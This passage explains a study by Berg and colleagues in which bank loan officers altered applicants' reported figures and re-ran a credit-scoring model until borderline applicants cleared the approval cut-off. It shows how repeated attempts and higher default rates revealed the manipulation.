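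Suppose the model approves applicants who score at least 60, and one scores 58. The officer lowers the figure for monthly living costs from €900 to €700 and runs the model again. The score rises to 61, and the bank records the loan as approved by the model.

The bank's system had kept the earlier attempts, so Berg and colleagues could count them. Officers ran the model more times for applicants whose first result just missed the cut-off. After the bank moved the cut-off, officers made the extra attempts for applicants who just missed the new one.

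Some second attempts were surely honest, since officers make typing errors and applicants forget payslips. But honest corrections should make a rating more accurate, and officers should have no more reason to make them when an applicant is close to the cutoff. Loans that took more attempts were also more likely to default, which suggests that officers were often changing the figures to improve the rating rather than to correct mistakes.

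The bank had taken away its officers' discretion so that their judgement, and their interest in lending more, could not affect the result. The officers still influenced it, but in a way that was harder to see. Counting how often they followed the model would not have revealed the problem, because the model had approved every loan they made.
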